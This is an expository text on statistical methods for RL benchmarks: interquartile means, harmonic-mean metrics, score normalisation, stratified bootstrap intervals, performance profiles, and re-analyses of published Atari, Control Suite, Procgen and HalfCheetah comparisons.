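A failure on a medium task does lower the IQM. If the run that scored 0.9 on the second medium task had scored zero, it would join the bottom quarter and push the best hard-task run, at 0.26, into the middle half. The IQM would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. The mean would fall less, from 1.25 to 1.19, because it divides the loss among 16 runs instead of eight. Pooled trimming can therefore make a benchmark score more sensitive than the mean to a failed run on one task and completely insensitive to a failed run on another.

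Lim and colleagues found the same pattern on Atari 100k. An agent's five runs on Boxing, Crazy Climber or Krull nearly all fell in the top quarter of its pooled scores, and its runs on games such as Private Eye and Seaquest nearly all fell in the bottom quarter. They conclude that the IQM removes entire tasks rather than statistical anomalies, and that it encourages researchers to neglect progress on the hardest games. They also name Freeway as a bottom-quarter game, but this can apply only to some agents, since its average of 0.75 across four agents puts it in the middle of the list.

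Omi and colleagues' use of the IQM removes tasks by design. They studied algorithms that learn from fixed sets of recorded behaviour, and gave each algorithm one score per data set, its average over the best quarter of the settings they had tried. For each algorithm, the IQM over 57 data sets then leaves out the 14 with the highest scores and the 14 with the lowest. Unlucky runs were unlikely to affect it, because averaging over only the best settings had already excluded the poorer results.

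Trimming within each task before averaging over tasks would keep every task in the summary, including the hard ones that pooled trimming can drop. But it would discard the worst runs on every task, so an algorithm that behaved like B on all of them would have an IQM of 87.2 on each, despite its failed runs.

Agarwal and colleagues write that no single metric is enough to evaluate progress. They recommend reporting the IQM with the optimality gap, the probability of improvement, and a performance profile, which is a curve that shows the whole distribution of scores. Their mean of the bottom 25% of runs covers exactly the low scores that the IQM leaves out.

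That answers the complaint about hard tasks well, but it is less useful for measuring consistency. In the example with four tasks, the bottom quarter contains every run on the hard task, whose scores are low but very consistent. An algorithm could score just as badly on this metric by failing in a quarter of its runs on every task. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to take the worst fraction of runs separately for each task, as the reliability metrics described earlier do.

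Summary scores can also hide how unevenly an algorithm performs across tasks. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules an exploring agent can use to choose its next goal. One multiplies a goal's novelty by how easily the agent can reach it, and the other adds the two. Multiplication matched or beat addition in aggregate, but its clearer advantage was much more consistent performance across environments.

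### Means that penalise weak results

Lim and colleagues propose an alternative that rewards balance. They divided the 26 Atari games into two halves according to how well the four earlier agents had done relative to humans. Their metric, Sym-HNS, is the harmonic mean of an agent's average scores on the halves:

Sym-HNS = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the mean score on the games that suit agents and b the mean on the games that suit humans. The harmonic mean can never exceed twice the smaller value. Scores of 1 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 5.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.82.

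The results of DIAMOND prompted this metric. DIAMOND is an agent that trains in a simulation generated by a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Of the agents compared, it had the highest overall mean, 1.46, but did worst on the games that suit humans. Its means on the two halves differed by a factor of 21, so they work out to about 2.79 and 0.13, which gives a Sym-HNS of about 0.25.

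Lim and colleagues say the older metrics fail to show this imbalance because large values dominate small ones. That is right for the mean, but it doesn't explain why the IQM, which discards the largest values, or the optimality gap, which caps them, also fails. They also object that the optimality gap ignores progress beyond human level, which is true, but the metric is designed to do that.

Sym-HNS also has weaknesses. Its division of the games depends on which four agents Lim and colleagues chose. Within each half it takes an ordinary mean, which one game can still dominate. Boxing and Krull together supply 45% of the four agents' total on the games that suit agents. JEDI, the agent that Lim and colleagues developed, comes first on Sym-HNS but second on the mean, the IQM and the optimality gap. Part of its lead may come from Bank Heist, where it was the first agent to exceed human level.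 A score of 1 on that game adds 0.08 to the mean for the game's half, on which the four earlier agents averaged only 0.19. The metric may still be sound, but it was introduced together with the agent that wins on it, so it needs testing on other agents. It also averages over runs before anything else, so it doesn't measure consistency between them.

The geometric mean, the M-th root of the product of M scores, also penalises weak results. *KernelGenBench* uses it rather than the median or the IQM for its main results because its scores are speed ratios. A program that runs twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another gets a geometric mean of 1, which is sensible for ratios. The geometric mean works badly for normalised game scores, because one zero makes the product zero and agents that play worse than random have negative scores. For the same reason, Lim and colleagues could not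 take a harmonic mean over all 26 games individually.

### How normalisation changes the ranking

Every normalisation also weights the tasks. It divides scores by the distance between the two reference points, so one point of raw score counts for more on tasks where that distance is small. Results on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with automatically generated levels, show how much this weighting can matter.

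Many papers on Procgen divide each score by that of PPO, the algorithm that most competing methods build on. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting scores are typically heavy-tailed, so a few games largely determine the mean. They recommend instead rescaling scores between each game's estimated minimum and maximum, which keeps the results below 1 and allows comparison with methods that aren't based on PPO. An invented example with two games and raw scores from 0 to 10 shows that the two scales can reverse a ranking.

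| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean, relative to PPO | Mean, between minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Algorithm X | 3 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Algorithm Y | 2 | 10 | 1.63 | 0.60 |

X wins on the first scale because PPO does poorly on game 1, so each raw point there counts eight times as much as one on game 2. On the second scale, a raw point counts the same on both games, and Y wins.

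The choice of scale affects the other metrics too. All the methods in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison beat PPO, so their optimality gaps are small and barely distinguish them when PPO's score is the target. On the scale from minimum to maximum, the gap is 1 minus the mean. Normalisation also affects which tasks' scores the IQM discards. If the easy task in the earlier example had a reference score four times as high, its runs would score between 0.75 and 0.83, and most would move into the middle half.

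Even widely accepted reference points need care. Some researchers compare Atari agents with human records instead of average players. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this because people set those records over many hours of play, while the agents get 30 minutes. Omi and colleagues give a score of 1 to the average return in the recorded data an algorithm learns from. If random play earns 0, a policy that earns 500 scores 1.25 if its training data average 400 and 2 if they average 250. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports, among other metrics, human-normalised scores clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping stops one game from dominating the mean but removes credit for play beyond human level.

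Other reference points depend on which methods are compared. In some of its figures, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* divides the results in each environment by the highest IQM any compared method reached there. Adding a method that beats the previous highest IQM in one environment lowers the other methods' scores there, and the differences between them then count for less in an average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the lowest and highest scores found when resampling the results, partly because a natural upper limit can be hard to determine. It also considers replacing scores with ranks, which avoids the problem of scale but has the drawbacks described earlier.

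*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, the position paper mentioned earlier, tests performance percentiles among other methods. A run's percentile is the share of another algorithm's runs that it equals or exceeds. Measured against B, every run of A gets 0.3, because each beats only B's three worst. Averaging these percentiles gives the probability of improvement, apart from ties. This metric depends only on the order of runs within each task, so rescaling a task's scores can't change it. A researcher still has to decide how much weight to give each task and each reference algorithm, and the paper compares equal weights with weights set by an adversarial game.

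### Choosing a summary after seeing the scores

A researcher who picks the metric after seeing the results can often find one that favours her algorithm. In the invented data, B's developer could report the IQM, and A's developer could report the mean of the worst 20%. Even if both agreed to use the optimality gap, they could still disagree about the target. With a target of 80, A is clearly ahead, with a gap of 6.5 against B's 16.3, but with a target of 100, B is slightly ahead. When there is no natural target, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets, which would show readers where the order changes.

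Reporting two metrics does not prevent a misleading ranking if the researcher also chooses the tasks. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random subsets of 10 to 20 data sets from their 57. In 25% of the subsets of ten and 15% of the subsets of 20, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap. By searching the subsets, they found, for each of three algorithms, a benchmark of 10 to 12 data sets on which it came first on both metrics. Published work commonly uses benchmarks of that size, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the data sets had been selected to favor an algorithm.

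Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that more sophisticated statistics can be abused in new ways. Researchers can prevent much of this abuse by fixing the tasks, reference points, metrics and targets before the final runs. Publishing the score of every run lets others calculate metrics the researchers left out, including performance on the worst runs of each task, but it can't reveal tasks they tried and never reported.

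## Intervals and performance profiles for a whole benchmark

Any aggregate score would change if the researcher trained every agent again, so readers need to know roughly how much. Student's method gives an interval for the mean of one task's runs. No comparably simple formula gives an interval for the interquartile mean (IQM) of 26 games, so researchers mostly use the bootstrap.

### Redrawing the runs

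Repeating the whole experiment many times would show how much a metric varies, but it would take too much compute. The bootstrap, which Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, uses the existing runs instead. It treats them as an estimate of all the runs the algorithm could produce and draws new samples from them. Each sample is as large as the original but drawn with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the metric over these samples estimates its spread over real experiments.

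The bootstrap measures uncertainty but doesn't improve the estimate. The redrawn values centre on the observed score, not the true one, so an unlucky set of runs gives an interval around a score that is too low. Redrawing adds no information about runs that nobody trained. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), which compares different programs for the same algorithm, therefore goes too far when it describes the redrawn results as representing the true distribution more accurately.

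For a benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs separately within each task. With M tasks and N runs on each, it works as follows:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random, with replacement, from that task's N scores.
2. Calculate the aggregate metric from all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

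Here is one redraw for an invented benchmark of two tasks with three runs each.

| | Original scores | One redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Task 2 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.9, 1.5 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| IQM (one score trimmed at each end) | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The example is small enough to list every possible redraw. Each task allows 3³ = 27 ordered draws, which makes 729 redraws in total. Their means range from 0.55 to 1.15, and the 95% interval is 0.65 to 1.05.

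If the program instead drew six scores from the combined pool, some redraws would consist mostly of runs from the easier second task. The standard deviation of the redrawn means would rise from 0.10 to 0.17 because the tasks differ in difficulty, not because of luck in training.

Real benchmarks have far too many possible redraws to list, so the program takes a random selection. Hesterberg considers 1,000 redraws adequate for a rough interval and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 for aggregate metrics. More redraws reduce only the noise from the random selection, which is usually much smaller than the uncertainty from having few runs.

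Agarwal and colleagues released rliable, a Python library that does these calculations. The user supplies each algorithm's scores, and the library returns the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals, as shown on its Google Research package page.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

An interval method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. To measure it, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, for 5,200 runs in all, and treated the scores from all of these runs as the truth. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, calculated an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

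Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to get close to 95% coverage, and for many games even 30 runs weren't enough. The lower figure matches the 20 or so runs that Patterson and colleagues needed on PuddleWorld. Intervals for the mean, median or IQM over all 26 games needed only about 5 to 10 runs per game, but with three runs even these were too narrow.

The experiment slightly overstates interval coverage for larger samples. It treats the score from all 200 runs as the true score, and a sample of 50 makes up a quarter of those runs, so its score tends to be closer to the true score than that of 50 new runs would be. This overlap alone would raise the measured coverage of a perfect 95% interval to nearly 98%. With ten runs or fewer, the effect is less than one percentage point.

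The problem with small samples is clearest with three runs on one task. A redraw gives the lowest possible average when it picks the worst run all three times, which has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the interval is the worst score. Likewise, the upper end is the best score. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If scores are symmetrical around their mean, that happens a quarter of the time, so the coverage is 75%. For algorithm B, 36 of the 120 ways to choose three of its ten runs give an interval that misses the ten-run mean of 74, compared with 29 for Student's method.

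Pooling tasks helps in two ways. Chance makes the estimated spread between runs too small on some tasks and too large on others, and these errors partly cancel when there are many tasks. An average over many tasks also follows a bell curve more closely than the scores on any one task do, so skewed scores on one task matter less.

Another error remains however many tasks there are. Scores lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, and the bootstrap measures spread around their own average. For the mean, this makes the redrawn spread too small by a factor of

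√((N − 1)/N),

which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.95 for ten. N is the number of runs per task, not the total, so 78 scores from 26 games with three runs each have the same bias as three scores from one game. Hesterberg met an extreme case in a British government survey of welfare fraud, which had only two people in each stratum. The bootstrap standard error was 29% too small, however many strata the survey covered.

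The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true mean when scores follow a bell curve. The single-task figures for five or more runs come from Hesterberg's approximation, and the others follow from the reasoning above.

| Runs per task | One task | Very many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

These values agree fairly well with what Agarwal and colleagues measured. Real single-game intervals do worse than the table suggests because scores on most games aren't normally distributed.

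Three-run intervals are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) calculated them from three runs on each of 56 Atari games, redrawing the 168 scores 50,000 times. According to the table, such an interval for the mean contains the true value about 89% of the time, and more redraws would not change that. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a higher nominal level when there are only three runs. For the mean over many tasks, using the 0.8th and 99.2nd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th would restore 95% coverage.

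### Why the simplest method did best

Agarwal and colleagues compared the percentile method with three alternatives. Statisticians usually prefer one of these, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), which shifts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skewness in the redrawn values. In theory, BCa's errors shrink as 1/n as the sample size n grows, while the percentile method's shrink only as 1/√n. On the DER runs, however, the percentile method had the best coverage, and its intervals were narrow compared with the other methods'.

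The theory describes large samples, and Hesterberg warns that a method with better large-sample behaviour can still do worse in small ones. BCa estimates its corrections from the same few runs, which adds noise. It also doesn't correct intervals that are too narrow, which is the main problem with three to ten runs. Averaging over 26 games probably leaves little skewness for it to correct. BCa could be the better choice for a single task with strongly skewed scores and many runs.

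The percentile method's win in this comparison doesn't show that it works well for small samples in general. Hesterberg says the common practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones is backwards. For a strongly skewed distribution, he found Student's interval more accurate than the percentile interval up to a sample size of 34. The bootstrap is useful for benchmarks mainly because it works for metrics such as the IQM without a special formula.

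### A less favourable test

*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, the 2024 position paper, reports much worse coverage. It compared eight algorithms on 14 classic small environments, treating the results of about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment as the true values. For each sample size, it simulated 1,000 complete experiments and counted one as a failure if any of the eight intervals missed its true value.

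With equal weights for all environments, the paper's text gives a minimum of 100 runs per algorithm and environment, although a figure caption gives 50 for what seems to be the same case. Even with 100 runs, the intervals averaged 0.15 in width on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, which is often too wide to identify the best algorithm.

This requirement is stricter than the one Agarwal and colleagues tested, because all eight intervals must be right at once. The position paper therefore divided the permitted 5% failure rate by 112, the number of algorithm–environment pairs, which gave each interval a nominal level of 99.96%. The ends of such an interval depend on the most extreme redraws, and ten or 25 runs provide little information about those. The paper also used the mean, which is more sensitive to failed runs than the IQM is, and divided scores by the average performance of other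 algorithms, which is itself uncertain.

The two results are compatible because ten runs per game can give a sound interval for one algorithm's aggregate score on Atari 100k, yet be too few to rank eight algorithms with 95% confidence in the whole ranking. Most papers make claims about rankings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting bootstrap intervals for the number of comparisons, but this correction makes accurate coverage harder to achieve with few runs.

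### New runs or new tasks

The stratified bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed, so its interval doesn't account for how performance might differ on other games. To include that uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues resampled the tasks as well as the runs, which made the intervals much wider on the full Atari benchmark of 55 games.

The average scores of the four Atari 100k agents discussed earlier show why. Two games, Boxing and Krull, dominate their mean. If a program redraws 26 games with replacement, 36% of the redraws omit Boxing and 26% include it at least twice, and each copy adds 0.24 to the mean. Boxing and Krull alone widen the 95% interval to at least about ±0.5.

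A formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If σ² is the typical variance between runs on a task and τ² is the variance between the true averages of different tasks, the variance of the mean score is

σ²/(MN) for new runs on the same tasks, and τ²/M + σ²/(MN) for new runs on new tasks.

If the runs on each of the 26 games have a standard deviation of 0.3, five runs per game give a standard error of 0.03 for the mean score on those same games. The standard error is at least 0.27 when that mean is used to estimate performance on new games. Most of this larger error comes from differences between games, so reducing it requires testing on more games rather than training more agents on the same ones.

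Redrawing tasks is useful when there is only one run per game, because redrawing runs then returns the same scores every time and gives an interval of zero width, which is obviously wrong. Redrawing tasks gives a wider interval, but it relies on the assumption that the games are a random sample from a larger population. Nobody chose the Atari games that way, and it isn't clear what the population would be. The interval shows how much a result depends on the particular mix of games, but its 95% shouldn't be taken literally for other kinds of tasks, such as controlling a robot.

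### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two algorithms by checking whether their intervals overlap. If they don't, the algorithms very probably differ. But intervals can overlap even when the data are good evidence of a difference.

Suppose one algorithm scores 0.50 ± 0.10 and another 0.65 ± 0.10. Their intervals, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.75, overlap. Because the errors are independent, the half-widths combine as √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14. This is less than their sum because it's unlikely that one score is far too low while the other is far too high. The difference is therefore 0.15 ± 0.14, and its interval of 0.01 to 0.29 excludes zero.

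The bootstrap can estimate this interval directly. In each repetition, the program redraws the runs of both algorithms, calculates both aggregate scores and records the difference. Agarwal and colleagues did this for median scores on Atari 100k with five runs per game. The interval was 0.01 to 0.21 for DrQ(ε)'s lead over DER and −0.09 to 0.18 for SPR's lead over DrQ. DrQ(ε) is a version of DrQ with standard exploration settings.

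The second interval includes zero, but as with A and B earlier, this doesn't show that the two algorithms are equal. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a lead for SPR that was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

Published comparisons sometimes report only that confidence intervals overlap. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) reports that its algorithm, AD, falls within the confidence interval of TD-MPC2 on a set of simulated control tasks. Its learning curves use 20 seeds for AD and three for TD-MPC2. If the aggregate comparison uses the same runs, TD-MPC2's interval is probably too narrow, and only an interval for the difference would show how far apart the two algorithms could be.

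### Performance profiles

An interval describes the uncertainty of one number, and one number can hide a great deal about the scores behind it. A performance profile is a curve that shows the whole distribution. For every score level τ, it gives the fraction of runs that score above τ:

F̂(τ) = (1/M) · Σₘ (1/N) · Σₙ 1[x_mn > τ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (This τ is a score level and has nothing to do with the variance τ² above.) The curve starts at 1 for very low levels and falls to 0, and a higher curve is better. With unlimited runs, it would approach

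F(τ) = (1/M) · Σₘ P(X_m > τ),

where X_m is the score of a random run on task m. Agarwal and colleagues print 1/N in front of this last sum in one place, evidently a slip for 1/M, since the sum runs over tasks.

Performance profiles come from research on optimisation software, which compares how quickly solvers find solutions to mathematical problems. According to *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017), Grishagin and later Strongin and Sergeyev had used similar graphs, but the method became mainstream only with Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002). Dolan and Moré divided each solver's time on a problem by the fastest solver's time, then plotted the share of problems on which this ratio was at most τ, so their curves rise instead of falling as τ increases.

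Dolan and Moré designed performance profiles to avoid the faults of average solving times. A few very hard problems can dominate an average, and researchers have to leave out every problem that some solver failed to solve, which penalises the most robust solvers. A profile keeps unsolved problems in the total without counting them as solved, and one problem among n can move the curve by at most 1/n. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) confirms that performance profiles are still a standard tool in the field.

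The reinforcement-learning version of performance profiles uses normalised scores instead of ratios to the best competitor, so adding another algorithm doesn't change the existing curves if the reference points are fixed. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a 95% uncertainty band for each curve from 2,000 stratified bootstrap resamples. They calculate the band separately at each score level, so the chance that it contains the entire true curve is lower than 95%.

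### Profiles of runs and profiles of task averages

An older kind of profile for Atari first averages the runs on each game, then plots the fraction of games whose average exceeds τ. This is a reasonable way to show, for example, on how many games an agent's average score reaches human level. But with few runs the profile is biased, for the same reason that the median of task averages is.

Algorithm B, for example, has a ten-run mean of 74, but the average exceeds 80 in 54 of the 120 ways to choose three of its runs, because those samples contain no complete failure. In a benchmark made up of such tasks, 45% of the task averages would appear to be above 80, when the correct figure is zero. By contrast, the expected fraction of individual runs above 80 is 70%, however many runs the researcher trains.

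A profile of individual runs is also smoother and less sensitive to outliers than a profile of each game's average score. With ten runs on each of 26 games, one unusually high-scoring run can move the profile of runs by at most 1/260. The same run could raise a game's average above the threshold and move the profile of averages by 1/26.

### Reading the metrics off the curve

Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, explain that readers can find the common aggregate metrics on a profile. For scores that are never negative:

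- The median over all runs is the score level at which the curve crosses a height of 0.5. It isn't the traditional median, which uses task averages.
- The mean is the whole area under the curve.
- The IQM is twice the area to the left of the curve between heights 0.25 and 0.75. The doubling is necessary because this strip contains only half the runs.
- The optimality gap is the area above the curve and below a height of 1, from a score of zero up to the target.

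The profiles of algorithms A and B, with only one task, are easy to describe.

| Score level | Runs of A above it | Runs of B above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 70 | 80% | 70% |
| 75 | 30% | 70% |
| 80 | 0% | 70% |
| 95 | 0% | 40% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

A's curve stays at 100% until a score of 68, then drops to zero by 79. B's curve begins to fall at 5, is almost flat between 12 and 85, and reaches zero at 101. The flat stretch is the gap between B's failed and successful runs. The area under each curve equals the mean score, 73.5 for A and 74.0 for B. B's curve crosses 50% between 90 and 94. The strip between 25% and 75% gives B's IQM as 88.8, which matches the value calculated with fractional weights.

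A profile also shows the failures that the IQM discards. They appear at the upper left, where B's curve has dropped to 80% while A's is still at 100%. The average of B's worst 20% of runs is 8.5, which is five times the area to the left of its curve between heights 0.8 and 1.

### When one curve is above the other

One algorithm stochastically dominates another if its curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. In symbols, X dominates Y if P(X > τ) ≥ P(Y > τ) for every τ, with strict inequality for at least one. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose X, whatever their attitude to risk, because X is at least as likely to exceed any given score. When the curves come from only a few runs, chance could produce this order.

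Agarwal and colleagues note that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. Neither A nor B dominates here, because their curves cross between 71 and 72. A user who needs a score above 50 should choose A, which always achieves it, while B falls short in one run out of five. A user who needs more than 80 must choose B. No further statistical analysis can settle the choice for both users, because they need different scores. An aggregate metric yields a single ranking only by giving some parts of the curve more weight than others.

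Dolan and Moré reached the same conclusion when they compared four solvers on problems in optimal control and parameter estimation. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. MINOS was the best choice for someone who wanted to solve 75% of them efficiently. SNOPT was often slower but solved over 90% of the problems, so it suited users who would rather wait longer than have the solver fail.

### What pooling hides

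A profile for a whole benchmark, like the pooled metrics discussed earlier, can't show whether a low score comes from a hard task or an unlucky run. An example with two invented algorithms, each run four times on each of two tasks, illustrates this.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Algorithm D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 |

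Their profiles are identical, and so is every metric read from them. But the task fully determines C's results, while D's depend entirely on luck. C is the better choice for a task like the second, and training D several times is better for a task like the first.

The uncertainty band gives a clue to the difference between C and D, because the stratified bootstrap resamples runs only within each task. Every resample of C gives the same scores, so the interval for its mean has zero width, while the interval for D extends from 0.2 to 0.8. But the band doesn't show which task's runs vary, and it narrows as more runs are added even if the algorithm stays just as erratic.

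One algorithm's pooled curve can also dominate another's even when it does worse on some tasks. Suppose X always scores 1 on one task and 3 on another, while Y always scores 2 and 0.5. X's pooled curve dominates Y's, although Y is twice as good on the first task. In the study of AD, the IQM left out Hopper, a harder task on which AD did particularly well, so AD looked slightly worse on that metric, although it beat SAC on the mean and the median.

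Plotting a separate profile for each task solves the problem if there are enough runs. With three runs, the curve for a single task has only three steps. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a profile can also show the returns of individual episodes, even for a single task, which helps in judging how reliable trained policies are. Running enough episodes for a detailed curve takes little compute, but the curve describes only the policies that produced those episodes.

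## What changed when published benchmark results were re-analysed

Agarwal and colleagues used interval estimates and performance profiles to check published comparisons on four benchmarks. Some claims were probably wrong and some held up, but for most there were too few runs to tell. In a case study, Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison on a single task, and the ranking probably reversed once they gave the losing algorithm better settings.

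### Atari 100k with 100 runs per game

Most published results on Atari 100k came from three or five runs per game, and only a few papers used 10 or 20. To find out how reliable such results were, Agarwal and colleagues retrained five influential algorithms that build on Rainbow: DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. They added DrQ(ε) as a sixth because the original DrQ program makes the agent act at random 5% of the time during testing, instead of the usual 0.1%.

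They trained each of the six algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, which made 15,600 runs. The coverage test described earlier added another 100 runs of DER per game, bringing the total to 18,200. At three to five hours each, the runs took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

Agarwal and colleagues used their large set of runs to estimate what results a smaller experiment might have produced. For each algorithm, they sampled as many runs per game as the original paper had used (5 for DER, OTR and DrQ, 10 for SPR and 20 for CURL). They then calculated the median score over games, the benchmark's usual summary, and repeated the process 100,000 times. The medians varied widely between samples, and the published medians were far above or below the expected value.

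This variation was large enough to put algorithms in the wrong order. OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the new runs suggest that DER may be better. Luck in the original runs could explain the reversal, but so could differences in implementation. Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of both algorithms because nobody had released code for them on this benchmark, and they changed one of DER's settings.

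Agarwal and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 runs are needed for the median on Atari 100k, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough. Even when they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, SPR, the medians could differ by 20%.

### Why "no significant difference" would also have misled

With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. An experiment this small could easily miss a real lead, so it would be wrong to summarise the result as "no improvement".

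If the true lead is 0.045, the midpoint of the interval, then by the reasoning behind the sample-size formula, an experiment with five runs per game would detect it only about 10% of the time. Such an experiment would usually produce a non-significant result whether or not SPR is better. Reaching 80% power would take about 90 runs per game.

SPR's lead over DER became significant only with more than 15 runs per game. Adding runs until a difference becomes significant usually produces too many false positives. That problem is less serious here because Agarwal and colleagues had 100 runs of every algorithm and used smaller samples of them to show what experiments with fewer runs would have found.

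### Overlapping results on the full Atari benchmark

Agents on the older Atari benchmark train for 200 million frames per game. Five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so Agarwal and colleagues analysed existing runs instead of training new ones. They had five runs per game for most algorithms, three for M-IQN and 11 for DreamerV2.

"Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" had claimed a higher median score for M-IQN than for Rainbow, but the two algorithms' confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and DQN also overlapped heavily, although researchers generally considered C51 much better. Overlap doesn't prove that two algorithms are equal, so both claims remain open.

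Part of C51's reputation may also come from a difference in optimizers, the methods that update a network's weights. The DQN whose results overlapped with C51's used Adam, a newer optimizer than the original DQN's. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) cites earlier work in which this change alone significantly improved DQN.

The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the metric. Rainbow's performance profile was higher than IQN's at score levels below twice the human average, and IQN's seemed higher above that. Rainbow therefore does better on the optimality gap to human level, while IQN can do better on a metric that gives more weight to very high scores. Recent algorithms typically had better medians and interquartile means than older ones, but seemed to do worse on games where agents score below human level.

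### Unstable ranks on the DeepMind Control Suite

Papers on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, often compare algorithms on six tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps. They typically claim an improvement if the mean score on each task is higher, however much the scores vary. Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed nine algorithms, eight of which had been reported to beat at least one of the others.

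The re-analysis resampled every algorithm's runs 200,000 times, ranked the algorithms on each task after every resample, and counted how often each one came first, second and so on. When we do the same for the invented algorithms A and B, ranking them by mean score, B comes first in about 54% of resamples and A in the rest. B's mean is higher in the original data, but a new experiment could easily put A ahead.

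Most of the nine algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat, and their intervals for the mean overlapped a great deal. Unstable ranks show that the data can't establish an improvement, but more runs might confirm some of the improvements, as with SPR and DER. The evidence is therefore too weak to support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that many of the reported improvements are spurious and result from randomness in the experiments.

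The comparison also didn't use only published results. The developer of one algorithm, Dreamer, supplied its runs, which used settings tuned for faster learning, including higher learning rates than in the original paper.

### What a 60% chance of improvement means on Procgen

For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability of improvement, which is the chance that an algorithm beats the one it was claimed to improve on. They used ten runs of each algorithm on each of the 16 games. UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR, so the data do not support the claim that it is better. Several other claimed improvements had a chance of only 50 to 70%.

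These figures give the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another, not the chance that a claim of improvement is true. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a figure of 70% on every game corresponds to means 0.74 standard deviations apart. Ten runs on each of 16 games would be enough to detect that difference almost every time, so an improvement can be beyond reasonable doubt even when the better algorithm wins only 70% of these comparisons.

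The average also doesn't show whether an algorithm's wins are concentrated in a few games or spread across all of them. An algorithm that wins every pairing on four of the 16 games and half the pairings on the rest would get 62.5%, and so would one that wins 62.5% of the pairings on every game. A user interested in those four games would have good reason to prefer the first. The Procgen figures do show that many improvements are smaller or less uniform than the claim that one method outperforms another suggests.

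One result was clear: all the methods in the comparison beat PPO.

### SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah

In their 2018 paper introducing SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues reported that DDPG, one of several algorithms in the comparison, performed much worse than SAC on HalfCheetah. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce this comparison with 30 runs per algorithm instead of the original five.

Patterson and colleagues first followed the paper's description. SAC's average score was lower than published, and its runs varied more. They also found a possible bug in software that the original experiment may have used for DDPG. When an episode reached its time limit, the software could treat the final state as a real ending, so the agent would learn that a simulated cheetah still running well could earn no further reward. They couldn't tell whether the bug had affected the original DDPG runs, so they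 tested DDPG with and without it, and the results differed.

SAC's code contained several choices that its paper had not mentioned. The most important was an exploration phase in which the agent acts completely at random for the first 10,000 steps. With this phase added, SAC's average closely matched the published one, but the runs still varied more than in the paper.

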